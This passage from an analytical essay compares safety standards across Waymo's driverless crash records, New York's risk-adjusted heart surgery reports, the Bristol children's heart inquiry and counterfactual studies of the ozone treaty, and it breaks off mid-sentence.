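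*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, the latest peer-reviewed paper on crash types, covers 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's cars to January 2025. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found that the cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer intersection crashes that set off an airbag (76% to 98%). The cars did not have a significantly higher crash rate than human drivers in any of the 11 crash types. The researchers work for Waymo, but others can repeat most of the analysis from public data.

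The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers. Its researchers reviewed the crash reports that Waymo and other companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22% of the crashes to the police. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) puts Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes 68% below the human rate, over about 50 million driverless miles. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to the company's own figure.

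The 68% reduction is based on only 64 crashes, so chance alone could put it anywhere from roughly 59% to 75%. It also depends on which crashes the researchers judged worth reporting. If they had included twice as many of Waymo's, the reduction would have been 36%. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where it had driven little. Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. IIHS included crashes without injuries, and Waymo weights the human crash rate towards dense streets, which raises that rate. These differences could explain some of the gap, but the size of Waymo's advantage in San Francisco is still uncertain.

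Waymo's results are not evidence about other companies' cars. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Chen and Shladover compared driverless cars with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Waymo crashed less often than the human drivers, while Cruise, then its main competitor, crashed much more often. Each company had driven about a million miles or less. IIHS couldn't calculate a crash rate for any company except Waymo, because the others don't publish their driverless miles. Without mileage, researchers can still compare the mix of crash types, as in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), but the mix doesn't show how often a company's cars crash, because it would be the same if the company had ten times as many crashes of every type.

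### Why deaths are still too rare to measure

About 1.2 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2024. At that rate, Waymo's 271 million miles would have produced about three deaths, though this is only a rough guide because the national figure includes freeways and country roads. A fleet that was 20% safer would average between two and three deaths over the same distance, a difference too small to detect. Showing a 20% reduction in deaths with the usual 95% confidence would take about 6 billion miles, more than 20 times what Waymo has driven. A larger reduction would take fewer miles to show.

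For this reason, Waymo doesn't report deaths separately. Instead, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but Waymo was testing its own product, and humans had caused the crashes. A self-driving car might kill people in ways that human drivers rarely do, which old crash records can't reveal.

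### Which human driver?

The average crash rate includes drivers who are sober, drunk, alert, exhausted or reading their phones. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, observes that a car with that crash rate is "somewhere between drunk and sober", and thinks approving one would be irresponsible.

To estimate how often a better driver would crash, Goodall used a study that recorded more than 3,500 American volunteers driving their own cars over 30 million miles. Analysts watched video of their crashes and of random moments of ordinary driving, and noted whether the driver was sober, rested, attentive and cautious. Goodall calls a driver with all four qualities a model driver. He calculated that drivers met this standard in about 18.7% of driving but only 12.3% of crashes, so model drivers crash about a third less often than average (12.3 / 18.7 ≈ 0.66).

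Attention accounts for most of the model driver's advantage. Excluding only drunk drivers barely changes the crash rate, because few of the study's volunteers drove drunk. The study also counted very minor bumps as crashes. Drunk drivers are involved in about 30% of American road deaths, so a model driver's advantage is probably much larger for fatal crashes.

Drivers with a child in the back seat crashed at half the model driver's rate and a third of the average driver's. Some of the difference may reflect where and when people drive their children, but it suggests that people can drive far more safely than they usually do.

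The next table applies Goodall's ratios to an imaginary car that is 10% safer than average and to the IIHS results for Waymo. It is only a rough guide, because Goodall's ratios include minor crashes that IIHS left out.

| Human comparator | Car 10% safer than average | Waymo, four cities | Waymo, San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 10% fewer crashes | 68% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Model driver | 35% more | 52% fewer | About the same |
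| Driver with a child in the back | 2.7 times as many | About the same | Twice as many |

The choice between an average and a careful driver as the standard determines whether a car slightly safer than the average driver passes, but it matters much less for Waymo's overall record. The company reports an 82% reduction in injury crashes, and a careful driver would have to be more than five times as safe as the average one to match that.

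Waymo says it compares its cars with all drivers because it wants to measure their effect on present road safety. The average is the right comparator for that purpose if the cars replace a representative mixture of drivers, but they may not. A model driver who switched to a car with the average crash rate would crash about 50% more often. A self-driving taxi mostly replaces another taxi, whose driver may be better or worse than average. Waymo says no public data are good enough to compare its cars with taxi and ride-hail drivers across a wide range of crashes.

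The comparison also depends on the human's car, since newer models have features such as automatic emergency braking. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. This implies that drivers of recent models had about 20% fewer injury claims than average, a real reduction but much smaller than Waymo's.

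In its simulations, Waymo compares its software with an unimpaired driver who is looking at the danger. It can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

### Britain's "careful and competent" driver

Britain has chosen the careful driver as its standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles, under which approved vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. British traffic law already uses that phrase to judge whether a person has driven carelessly or dangerously.

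The law describes how someone ought to drive and doesn't refer to any group whose crashes could be counted, so the draft principles concern behaviour. According to the ministerial statement *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, they cover control of the vehicle, noticing and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, dealing with other road users, and adapting to road conditions.

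An examiner can check how a car behaves before it has driven the millions of miles needed for useful crash statistics. But people can disagree about whether a car drove carefully, as they disagree about what is reasonable under ALARA. A car might also obey every rule and still crash often, for instance by braking in ways that surprise the drivers behind it. Crash rates would reveal that, so the government needs both kinds of evidence.

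The Act isn't yet fully in force. Ministers said in 2025 that they aimed to bring all of it into force in the second half of 2027. According to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the government published ten draft principles on 17 June 2026 and took comments until 9 September. Once final, the principles will guide ministers in deciding which vehicles to approve. A 2018 law already let ministers list vehicles as self-driving, but as of June 2026 they had not listed any (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026).

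Even a careful human driver may be too low a standard. If Goodall's ratio holds for injury crashes, a company could match the model driver and still injure people almost four times as often as Waymo does. Judge Hand's reasoning about the tugboats would suggest a stricter standard, since one company has already shown that machines can do better. The Act's wording sets a minimum, so regulators could ask for more as the technology improves. Unless they did, a company that had comfortably beaten the human driver would have little reason to improve.

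### The case against waiting for a nearly perfect car

A standard can also be too high. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, of the American research institute RAND, built a model to estimate how many people would die while regulators waited for better cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) presents two of its scenarios:

- Regulators admit self-driving cars in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average driver. The cars become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of all miles after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million American lives.
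- Regulators wait until 2040, when the cars are nearly perfect. People adopt them faster, and they reach 80% of miles in 30 years. By 2070 they have saved 580,000 lives.

Waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths, even though every self-driving car in the second scenario is excellent. Suppose 40,000 people would otherwise die on the roads each year. If self-driving cars account for 5% of miles and are 10% safer, they save 200 lives a year. If they account for 80% of miles and are 90% safer, they save 28,800. The early cars save few lives directly, but in the model they matter because they make widespread, much safer self-driving cars arrive sooner.

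Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in all of them, and in the short term in most. But this agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because users of the model have to supply the most important facts about the future. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, are clear that it doesn't predict how fast people adopt the cars or how fast the cars improve. The result depends on several assumptions:

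- A strict standard delays the cars by many years.
- Cars improve mainly by driving on public roads, so test fleets and simulations can't get them most of the way.
- People buy cars that are only slightly safer than they are.
- The cars don't cause so much extra driving that the gain disappears.
- Human-driven cars don't become much safer in the meantime.

Russ Martin, of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, called the analysis "deeply speculative" in Medical Xpress (2017). He pointed out that there was no agreed way to measure the cars' safety or compare them with human drivers. Kalra's spouse ran a company developing self-driving vehicles. RAND disclosed the relationship and said it had not influenced the work.

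Waymo's history since then counts against the second assumption. The company achieved its present record without first selling millions of slightly safer cars. It used a few fleets of taxis, whose total mileage is less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year. But it did need public roads, and no company could have met a rule that demanded statistical proof of near-perfection before any driverless service could open. If the cars really prevent 95% of serious crashes, the slow expansion has also meant that people were seriously hurt in ordinary cars who would have been safe in a Waymo.

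Kalra herself raised the strongest objection to admitting cars as soon as they beat the average driver. She warned that a backlash after a crash "could grind the industry to a halt", which might lead to more deaths than waiting. Users of the model set the speed of adoption directly, so early crashes slow it only if the user decides they should. Kalra concluded that the right standard probably lies between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

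One crash has partly tested whether a backlash would spread beyond the company involved. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which ran her over and then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, saying among other things that the company had withheld video of the dragging. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. The crash helped to destroy Cruise, but Waymo kept expanding. This suggests that a backlash can be limited to the company that caused it, although a single case can't rule out a wider one.

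### How much safer the public wants the cars to be

*How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) reports a survey in which 499 people in Tianjin, China, considered a series of accident risks. Some were told that the risks came from human drivers, and others that they came from self-driving cars. The researchers found the levels of risk that equal shares of the two groups would accept and divided one level by the other, so nobody had to compare human drivers and self-driving cars directly.

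By this measure, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be "tolerable", a 75% to 80% reduction in risk. Half the respondents wanted a risk about a hundred times lower than the current one, a level the researchers called "broadly acceptable". The two terms match the bands in Britain's nuclear framework.

Goodall found that the survey's instructions gave American crash rates only about a quarter of the real ones, which may have led people to ask for lower risks than they otherwise would. This casts more doubt on the hundredfold figure than on the ratio between the two kinds of car, since both groups read the same numbers.

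Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey in South Korea and found that people there also wanted the risk of death to be lower in self-driving cars, by a factor of about 5.5, compared with 4.7 in China. For injuries, the figures were 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China.

The Korean respondents didn't find the risk from human drivers acceptable either. Half of them would accept a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000, but the actual risk was more than eight times higher. As in the 1978 study of acceptable risk, people were living with a danger they considered too great, so these answers don't reliably predict what people will refuse to ride in.

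Liu, Wang and Vincent also asked 292 Chinese students to imagine riding in either a human-driven or a self-driving taxi, both of average safety. The students found the self-driving taxi's risk less acceptable, and the statistical evidence was suggestive of lower trust, rather than fear, as the reason. If that is right, people may demand less safety as they gain experience with self-driving cars, or more after a bad crash.

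People give a different answer when asked about percentiles. Goodall describes a survey by Nees of 504 people recruited online, 81% of whom rated themselves safer than the median driver. The typical respondent wanted a self-driving car to rank about nine percentile points above themselves, and most wanted one in the 95th to 99th percentile. This standard is stricter than it sounds, because many people never crash in their lives, so a car in the 99th percentile might never be allowed to crash.

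Waymo would meet the Chinese and Korean surveys' standards for injuries, since its cars have 5.6 times fewer injury crashes than average drivers. They have about 19 times fewer serious crashes, which would meet a fivefold standard but not a hundredfold one. The surveys' strictest demands concern deaths, and Waymo's cars have not driven far enough to show whether they meet them.

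## Heart surgery: judging results by the difficulty of the cases

A surgeon who operates on the sickest patients will usually lose more of them than an equally good surgeon who operates on healthier ones. To adjust for this, New York State estimates how many of a heart surgeon's patients would have died under an average surgeon, and compares that number with how many did die. The method needs thousands of similar cases with known results, which heart surgery provides. Nobody has comparable data for nuclear meltdowns, or for estimating how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe.

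The state began collecting the data in 1989, after its health commissioner saw that death rates at some hospitals had been much higher than at others for several years in a row. Nobody could tell how much of the difference came from the patients and how much from the care. The health department published adjusted death rates for each hospital in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992 (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003, *Is More Information Better?*). The best-known figures are for coronary bypass surgery, in which a surgeon uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blockage near the heart.

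### How New York calculates the score

Hospitals send the state about 40 facts about each patient, such as age and whether the patient's kidneys have failed. Statisticians work out which of these facts go with a higher chance of death, and how strongly, across all the state's patients. This gives every patient a predicted chance of dying. Adding up the predictions for one surgeon's patients gives that surgeon's expected deaths. The adjusted death rate, as defined in New York State Department of Health's *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (2018), is then:

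adjusted rate = (observed deaths ÷ expected deaths) × state average

Take two invented surgeons in a state where 2.5% of bypass patients die.

| | Surgeon A | Surgeon B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and their predicted risk | 100 at 8%, 100 at 2% | 50 at 2%, 150 at 1% |
| Expected deaths | 10 | 2.5 |
| Observed deaths | 8 | 4 |
| Raw death rate | 4% | 2% |
| Observed ÷ expected | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Adjusted death rate | 2% | 4% |

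Surgeon A's raw death rate is twice surgeon B's, but adjusting for the difficulty of the cases makes B's rate twice A's, because B lost four patients from a group in which an average surgeon would have lost two or three.

This kind of reversal also happens with real hospitals. In 2015 Maimonides Medical Center in Brooklyn lost 3.14% of its bypass patients and Buffalo General lost 2.11%. Maimonides had the sickest patients in the state, with a predicted death rate of 2.28%, compared with 1.25% at Buffalo General. After adjustment for this difference, Maimonides had the lower death rate, 2.14% against 2.62%.

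Adjusting for difficulty doesn't remove the effect of luck, however. An average surgeon with B's patients would lose four or more about a quarter of the time. The department publishes a 95% range for each adjusted rate, and the ranges for Maimonides and Buffalo overlap almost completely. Both include the 2015 state average of 1.56%, so patients had little reason to prefer either hospital.

Only one of the 38 hospitals differed from the average that year by more than chance would explain. University Hospital in Brooklyn lost six of 36 patients, when the model predicted fewer than one death. Three hospitals had no deaths, but they had done too few operations to show that they were better than average. The department pools three years of operations to judge individual surgeons, which helps, though many surgeons still have few deaths.

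### Why an average score may still be a bad one

The method's most important limit is that it compares surgeons only with each other. The department defines a surgeon's expected death rate as the rate the surgeon would have if their performance were "identical to the state performance". A surgeon with an average score is therefore as good as the state's other surgeons, who may all be doing badly.

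Suppose every surgeon in the invented state adopts a bad technique and deaths double. When the statisticians refit the model to the new data, each patient's predicted risk doubles too. Surgeon A now has 16 deaths against 20 expected, so A's ratio is still 0.8. An attentive reader would notice that the state's average death rate had risen from 2.5% to 5%, but no surgeon's ratio would have changed.

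The actual state average death rate rose from 1.22% in 2014 to 1.56% in 2015, an increase of more than a quarter. Sicker patients or bad luck may explain the rise. But the 2015 comparison between hospitals can't show whether they do, because the statisticians fitted the model to that year's deaths, which makes expected and observed deaths match for the state as a whole.

New York's standard is a comparator standard that allows for the difficulty of the cases. It has the weakness that Judge Hand saw in the tugboat case, which is that someone can get an average score while neglecting a precaution that everyone else neglects too. If no tug had carried a radio, an owner who lost the usual number of barges in a storm would have had an average score.

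One remedy is to keep using an old model, so that today's surgeons have to match the results of, say, ten years ago. Both decline and progress would then be visible. Another is to fit the model only to the best hospitals. If they lose 40% fewer patients than average at the same level of risk, surgeon A's expected deaths fall from ten to six, and A's eight deaths are then a third more than expected. This comes much closer to an achievable standard. But whoever sets it needs a lot of data to tell the best hospitals from the luckiest. If three hospitals have no deaths in one year, that could be luck, and it doesn't prove that surgeons can achieve a death rate of zero.

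### Whether the reports made surgery safer

The death rate after bypass surgery fell quickly once the programme began. Edward Hannan, who advised the state on the method, and his colleagues reported the results in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (1994). Between 1989 and 1992, the raw death rate fell 21%, from 3.52% to 2.78%, and the rate adjusted for the difficulty of the cases fell 41%, from 4.17% to 2.45%.

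The adjusted rate fell further because, according to their records, the patients had become much sicker. Their predicted death rate rose from 2.62% to 3.54%. So more than half of the adjusted improvement depends on whether those records are right.

Hospitals have an incentive to record more illness, because doing so lowers their adjusted death rates. If surgeon B's staff noted enough extra conditions to raise the expected deaths from 2.5 to 4, B's adjusted rate would fall from 4% to the state average of 2.5%, although the same four patients had died. Green and Wintfeld, in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (1995), found that the share of New York's bypass patients recorded as having chronic lung disease rose from about 7% in 1989 to about 17% in 1991. The patients' actual health is unlikely to have changed that much in two years.

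The extra diagnoses may have been real. Staff may simply have recorded lung disease more thoroughly once it affected scores. But in that case the model underestimated how sick the 1989 patients were, and the adjusted figures still exaggerate the improvement. The department checks samples of medical records, looks for unusual patterns of reporting, and makes hospitals correct serious errors. These checks should catch invented illnesses more easily than generous diagnoses of borderline cases.

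A better test compares New York with the rest of the country using raw death rates, which nobody can lower by recording patients as sicker. Peterson and colleagues did this for elderly patients in *The Effects of New York's Bypass Surgery Provider Profiling* (1998). Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 33% in New York and 19% nationally. They also found no sign that elderly New Yorkers were losing access to the operation or leaving the state more often to get it.

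This drop suggests that the reports helped. The department adds that hospitals changed how they cared for patients after seeing their scores, and that its advisers visited some of the hospitals with problems. But the death rate among people who had surgery can also fall because surgeons stop operating on the patients most likely to die.

### Whether surgeons avoided the sickest patients

In theory, risk adjustment removes the reason to turn sick patients away, since a patient with a 10% risk of dying adds 0.1 to the surgeon's expected deaths. But surgeons know things about their patients that the model leaves out. Suppose the model puts a frail man's risk at 10%, and the surgeon who has examined him puts it at 20%. If the surgeon is right, ten patients like him would add one expected death and about two actual deaths, so a surgeon who cared only about the score would refuse them all.

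Dranove and colleagues point out that surgeons may avoid sick patients even if the model is right on average, because a few unlucky deaths can ruin a reputation and a few lucky survivals do much less to improve one. Weak surgeons have an extra motive if their results are worst with the sickest patients, since operating on healthier patients makes them harder to distinguish from better surgeons.

The researchers needed a group of patients whom surgeons couldn't choose, so they studied elderly people admitted to hospital with heart attacks, whether or not they later had surgery. The data covered about 1.8 million patients from 1987 to 1994. The researchers compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania, which started publishing similar results in 1992, with changes in other states over the same years. They measured how sick patients were by how much hospital care they had received in the year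 before.

They found that bypass patients in the two states became about 4% to 5% healthier on this measure, relative to bypass patients elsewhere, while heart attack patients did not. A heart attack patient's chance of having a bypass within a year rose from 13% by somewhat less than one percentage point, and all of the increase was among healthier patients. This may explain why Peterson and colleagues saw no loss of access, since the total number of bypasses can rise even as surgery shifts from sick patients to healthy ones.

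The sicker patients also fared worse. The share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by more than two percentage points, from a base of about 9%. They had more repeat heart attacks, and in one version of the analysis more of them died. Yet when the researchers looked only at people who had bypass surgery, as earlier studies had done, the share who died within a year fell by about one percentage point. The reports could therefore look successful when only surgery patients were counted, even if they looked like a failure across the whole population.

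The evidence that surgeons became more selective is fairly strong. In a 1996 survey by Schneider and Epstein, 63% of heart surgeons said the reports had led them to accept only healthier candidates, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to place very ill patients. Surgeons who disliked public scoring had some reason to exaggerate, but their answers are consistent with the hospital data.

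The conclusion that the reports did more harm than good is less secure. Only two states had introduced them, so any other change in those states' heart care could have affected the results. The higher death rate among sicker patients was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. The researchers also found one benefit, which was that teaching hospitals began to treat a larger share of the sickest patients. They caution that the study covers at most the first four years of reporting, before many weak surgeons would have had time to improve or quit.

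Later work hasn't resolved the conflict between rewarding good care and rewarding the choice of easy patients. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) discusses a study by Chen and Meinecke and concludes that report cards affect the quality of care and the choice of patients only when the public can see them. If so, a state that kept the scores private would give surgeons less reason to avoid difficult patients, but it would also lose the improvement in care.

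Since 2006, New York's public reports have left out patients in cardiogenic shock, whose blood pressure has fallen dangerously low because the heart is failing. Surgery may be the best chance for some of them, but they are also the patients surgeons are most tempted to turn away to protect their scores. The state wanted to remove that temptation. The exclusion affects only about 1% of heart operations, but it prevents the public from seeing who treats these patients well.

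As a more general solution, Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting on everyone with an illness instead of only those who have an operation. A hospital couldn't then improve its score by refusing to operate on a heart attack patient, because the patient's death would count against it either way.

### The children's heart unit at Bristol

In New York, people feared that surgeons would refuse hard cases. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, in the west of England, surgeons kept operating on babies and said so many died because the cases were difficult. A public inquiry under Ian Kennedy, a professor of law, examined the work the heart unit did from 1984 to 1995.

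The inquiry concentrated on open-heart surgery on children under one. The Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry's *Learning from Bristol* (2001) estimates that there were 30 to 35 more deaths between 1991 and 1995 than a typical English unit would have had. Because this figure comes from comparing totals, nobody can say which children would have lived. The death rate was probably double that of England as a whole. It was also roughly double in five of the seven years from 1988 to 1994, when other units were improving quickly.

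*Quality of surgery was not the only problem at Bristol* (Dyer, 1999), a report from the hearings, states that Bristol had the most excess deaths of the 12 centres doing this surgery. Some centre has to come last, so the ranking alone proves little. The size and persistence of the gap are much better evidence. The inquiry's statisticians did not believe that chance or flaws in the data could explain the gap.

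James Wisheart, one of the unit's two surgeons, believed that he had an unusually high proportion of difficult cases. Janardan Dhasmana, the other, attributed his poor results in a new operation on newborn babies partly to a learning curve. He thought it inevitable that a surgeon's early results would be poor and improve with practice. Staff also argued that the numbers were too small to judge, and that matters would improve once a new surgeon arrived and the service moved to a single site.

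None of these explanations was absurd. Bristol did only a few dozen of these operations a year. In 1990 its results seemed to have recovered: the inquiry's chronology records five deaths in 39 operations, which compared well with the national figures. But a unit where one baby in five died on average would do at least that well by chance in about 18% of years. The inquiry's experts found that the staff could have detected the problem by combining three years of results, but the staff didn't do this.

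The inquiry's experts found that differences in the mix of patients did not account for the higher death rate. The excess remained after they set aside the two riskiest kinds of operation. *Mortality and volume of cases in paediatric cardiac surgery*, a letter in the *BMJ*, cites an estimate by the statistician David Spiegelhalter that Bristol's low number of operations explained only 12% to 17% of the excess deaths.

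The inquiry also asked teams of doctors and nurses to read the notes of 80 children, a sample weighted towards younger children and those who had died. They judged the care less than adequate for 30% of the children, and in 9% of cases thought better care might have changed the outcome. The main problems were delays before surgery, disorganised intensive care and a service split between two hospitals. This evidence has the advantage of not depending on death rates, though the reviewers didn't read notes from other units for comparison.

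Any judgment of the staff should make some allowance for hindsight. The inquiry accepted that they had no agreed standard and no reliable way to adjust for the difficulty of their cases. National figures arrived about 18 months late, and surgeons distrusted them, suspecting that other units under-reported deaths. Leslie Hamilton, who advised the inquiry, thought that in the late 1980s every unit would have carried on and hoped to improve. Even so, the inquiry concluded that the staff had enough evidence by 1990 to stop and review their results, and that by 1992 the results plainly raised questions about the unit.

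In *Hospitals as cultures of entrapment*, Weick and Sutcliffe (2003) draw on the psychology of commitment to suggest why capable and hard-working people explained the evidence away for so long. People who have publicly chosen a course of action, and can't easily reverse it, look for reasons why it was right, and those reasons then influence what they notice. Bristol's surgeons had publicly committed themselves to running a specialist centre. Once they had explained a death by the difficulty of the case, they no longer counted it as evidence against the unit, and the next death was easier to explain the same way.

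This account fits the facts well, but Weick and Sutcliffe were reinterpreting a single disaster whose outcome they already knew. The inquiry put more weight on a simpler failure. Each organisation that might have monitored the unit thought another was doing it, so nobody outside challenged the surgeons' explanations. The two accounts are compatible, and both imply that someone with no stake in the unit should have reviewed its results.

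After a new surgeon arrived from Melbourne in 1995, Bristol's death rate for these operations fell below the national average. Death rates fell across the country too, so the new surgeon doesn't deserve all the credit. But the improvement makes it hard to believe that the region's babies had been too difficult to treat for Bristol to match other hospitals' results.

### Telling a fair allowance from an excuse

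Surgeons at Maimonides could truthfully say that their patients were unusually sick. Wisheart wrongly said the same about his patients at Bristol. The Maimonides claim was more reliable, even if the surgeons there were no more honest than Wisheart, because staff recorded each patient's condition before surgery and the state weighted those conditions the same way for every hospital. The Bristol surgeons relied on their own logs, and could decide after a child had died that the case had been unusually hard.

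Surgeons deserve credit for taking on babies with severe defects, but a hospital should get no credit for cases that became harder because babies had to wait for its operating theatre. A quarter of Bristol's excess deaths were among children who had surgery shortly before their first birthday. The inquiry suspected that the unit had delayed some operations and then fitted them in before the children turned one, to protect its status as a specialist centre for infants. New York's formula measures how sick patients are when they reach surgery, so a hospital that let its patients deteriorate would get credit for treating harder cases.

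Difficulties that everyone shares can't explain why one unit does worse. Bristol was short of money, nurses and heart specialists, but the inquiry noted that other English units had similar shortages and fewer children died in them. If no unit had done better, the surgeons could reasonably have blamed the shortages, which would have reflected very badly on the government.

A learning curve is a legitimate explanation for poor early results only if the results then improve. Staff can state in advance how much improvement they expect, and after how many operations they will stop if they don't see it. Hamilton said that by 1999 a unit that had tried and failed to improve an operation's results would stop doing the operation. Bristol had no such rule in the early 1990s, so staff could keep citing the learning curve after another bad year.

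Even a fair allowance for difficulty only helps to judge the surgeon, and doesn't make the operation safer for the patient, who might do better with another surgeon. If Bristol's babies had been the hardest to treat in England, their parents would have had an even stronger reason to take them to the surgeons with the best results in hard cases.

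## The ozone layer: judging results by what would have happened otherwise

Scientists judge the treaty that protects the ozone layer by comparing the real atmosphere with a simulated one in which governments never restricted ozone-destroying chemicals. They use this counterfactual standard because the world has only one ozone layer, so they can't compare it with others as New York compares heart surgeons. The case for such a standard is unusually good here because laboratory experiments and decades of measurements show how the chemicals destroy ozone.

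The ozone layer lies about 15 to 30 kilometres up and absorbs ultraviolet light that causes sunburn and skin cancer. Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1930s, mostly in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs are so stable that they drift up past the ozone layer intact. Ultraviolet light then breaks them apart, releasing chlorine atoms that each destroy ozone over and over. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of this in 1974.

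In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning dramatically every spring. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units and count any area below 220 as part of the "ozone hole". According to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026), the lowest reading each year fell from 194 in 1979 to 124 in 1985 and 73 in 1994. In September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, the first treaty to limit CFCs. It now has 198 parties, which is every country in the world.

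### How scientists simulate the world without controls

Researchers call these simulations "world avoided" studies. They usually work like this:

1. The researchers assume that emissions would have kept growing at a certain rate, most often 3% a year.
2. They calculate how much of each chemical would have built up in the air, given how long it lasts there.
3. They put those amounts into a computer model of the atmosphere's chemistry and climate.
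4. They run the model again with actual emissions and compare the two results. They can check the second run against real measurements.
5. Some researchers go on to estimate how much more ultraviolet light would have reached the ground, and how many more people would have developed skin cancer.

The best-known study, *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009), was led by NASA scientists and assumed 3% annual growth from the mid-1970s, about half the rate of the early 1970s. In the simulation, the world had lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. The loss sped up in the 2050s, when the air over the tropics became cold enough for the reactions that now cause the Antarctic hole. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern summer.

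Chipperfield and colleagues (2015) also assumed 3% growth, but from 1987 to 2013. They estimated that without the treaty, the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by 2013 and ultraviolet radiation in Britain about 14% stronger. Van Dijk and colleagues (2013) estimated that by 2030 the treaty would be preventing about 2 million cases of skin cancer a year, or 14% of the cases that would otherwise occur.

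CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. IISD, a research institute that follows treaty negotiations, cites an estimate that the original measures will avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050. Young and colleagues (2021) put the total warming averted at about 2.5°C by 2100. About 0.8°C of that would have come from extra ultraviolet light damaging plants, which would then have absorbed less carbon dioxide. This is the least certain part, because nobody has seen how forests grow under so much ultraviolet light.

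The atmospheric science behind these studies is strong. In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) worked out the pattern that falling levels of ozone-destroying chemicals should produce at different heights and in different months, and found it in satellite records with about 95% confidence. This is good evidence that cutting the chemicals heals the ozone layer. But it can't show how much of the chemicals people would have released without the treaty, which depends on economics and politics.

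### How much of the credit belongs to the treaty

Small differences in the assumed growth rate lead to large differences in emissions over several decades. The table shows emissions without controls as multiples of their 1987 level. The last column gives total emissions from 1987 to 2065, expressed as the number of years it would take to emit that amount at the 1987 rate.

| Yearly growth | Emissions in 2013 | Emissions in 2065 | Total, 1987 to 2065 |
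|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.2 times | 10 times | About 300 years' worth |
| 2% | 1.7 times | 4.7 times | About 185 years' worth |
| 1% | 1.3 times | 2.2 times | About 117 years' worth |
| None | The same | The same | 78 years' worth |

At 1% growth the world would have released well under half as much by 2065 as at 3%. The collapse over the tropics would then have come much later, if at all. This is a good reason to trust Chipperfield's results for 2013 more than Newman's for 2065.

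A rate of 3% was reasonable in light of earlier growth, but growth had already stopped once. Production of the two main CFCs peaked in 1974 and then fell for several years, as consumers turned away from spray cans and the United States banned most of them in 1978. Production began growing again in the early 1980s. Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which nobody ever regulated the chemicals, so their comparison includes the benefits of these earlier changes. The Montreal Protocol can't be credited with the whole difference, because some of it comes from changes made about a decade before the Protocol existed.

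People would also have noticed the damage. It's hard to believe that governments would have let emissions grow for 78 years while the ozone hole spread and skin cancer became much more common. The most realistic alternative to the 1987 treaty may be a similar treaty ten years later. Ten more years of 3% growth would have added about 11 years' worth of emissions at the 1987 rate. Because CFCs last for decades, these emissions would have caused serious harm, but far less than losing two-thirds of the ozone layer.

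Some economists have argued that governments would have made the first cuts without a treaty. Murdoch and Sandler (1997) studied the reductions that 61 countries made in the late 1980s, before the treaty's limits took effect. They found a pattern consistent with each country acting in its own interest, and suggested that the treaty may mostly have formalized cuts that countries were already willing to make. A 1988 estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency, cited by the economist Scott Barrett, supports part of this argument. It put the benefits to the United States of cutting CFCs on its own at about $1.4 trillion and the costs at about $21 billion.

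The history of the chemical industry, however, suggests that producers would not have replaced CFCs without regulation. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Substitutes cost more than CFCs, so few customers would have chosen them voluntarily. The American estimate also doesn't explain why poorer countries, which had less to gain and less money to spend, gave up CFCs too.

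Helm and Sprinz (2000), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, proposed a score that makes this kind of dispute easier to follow:

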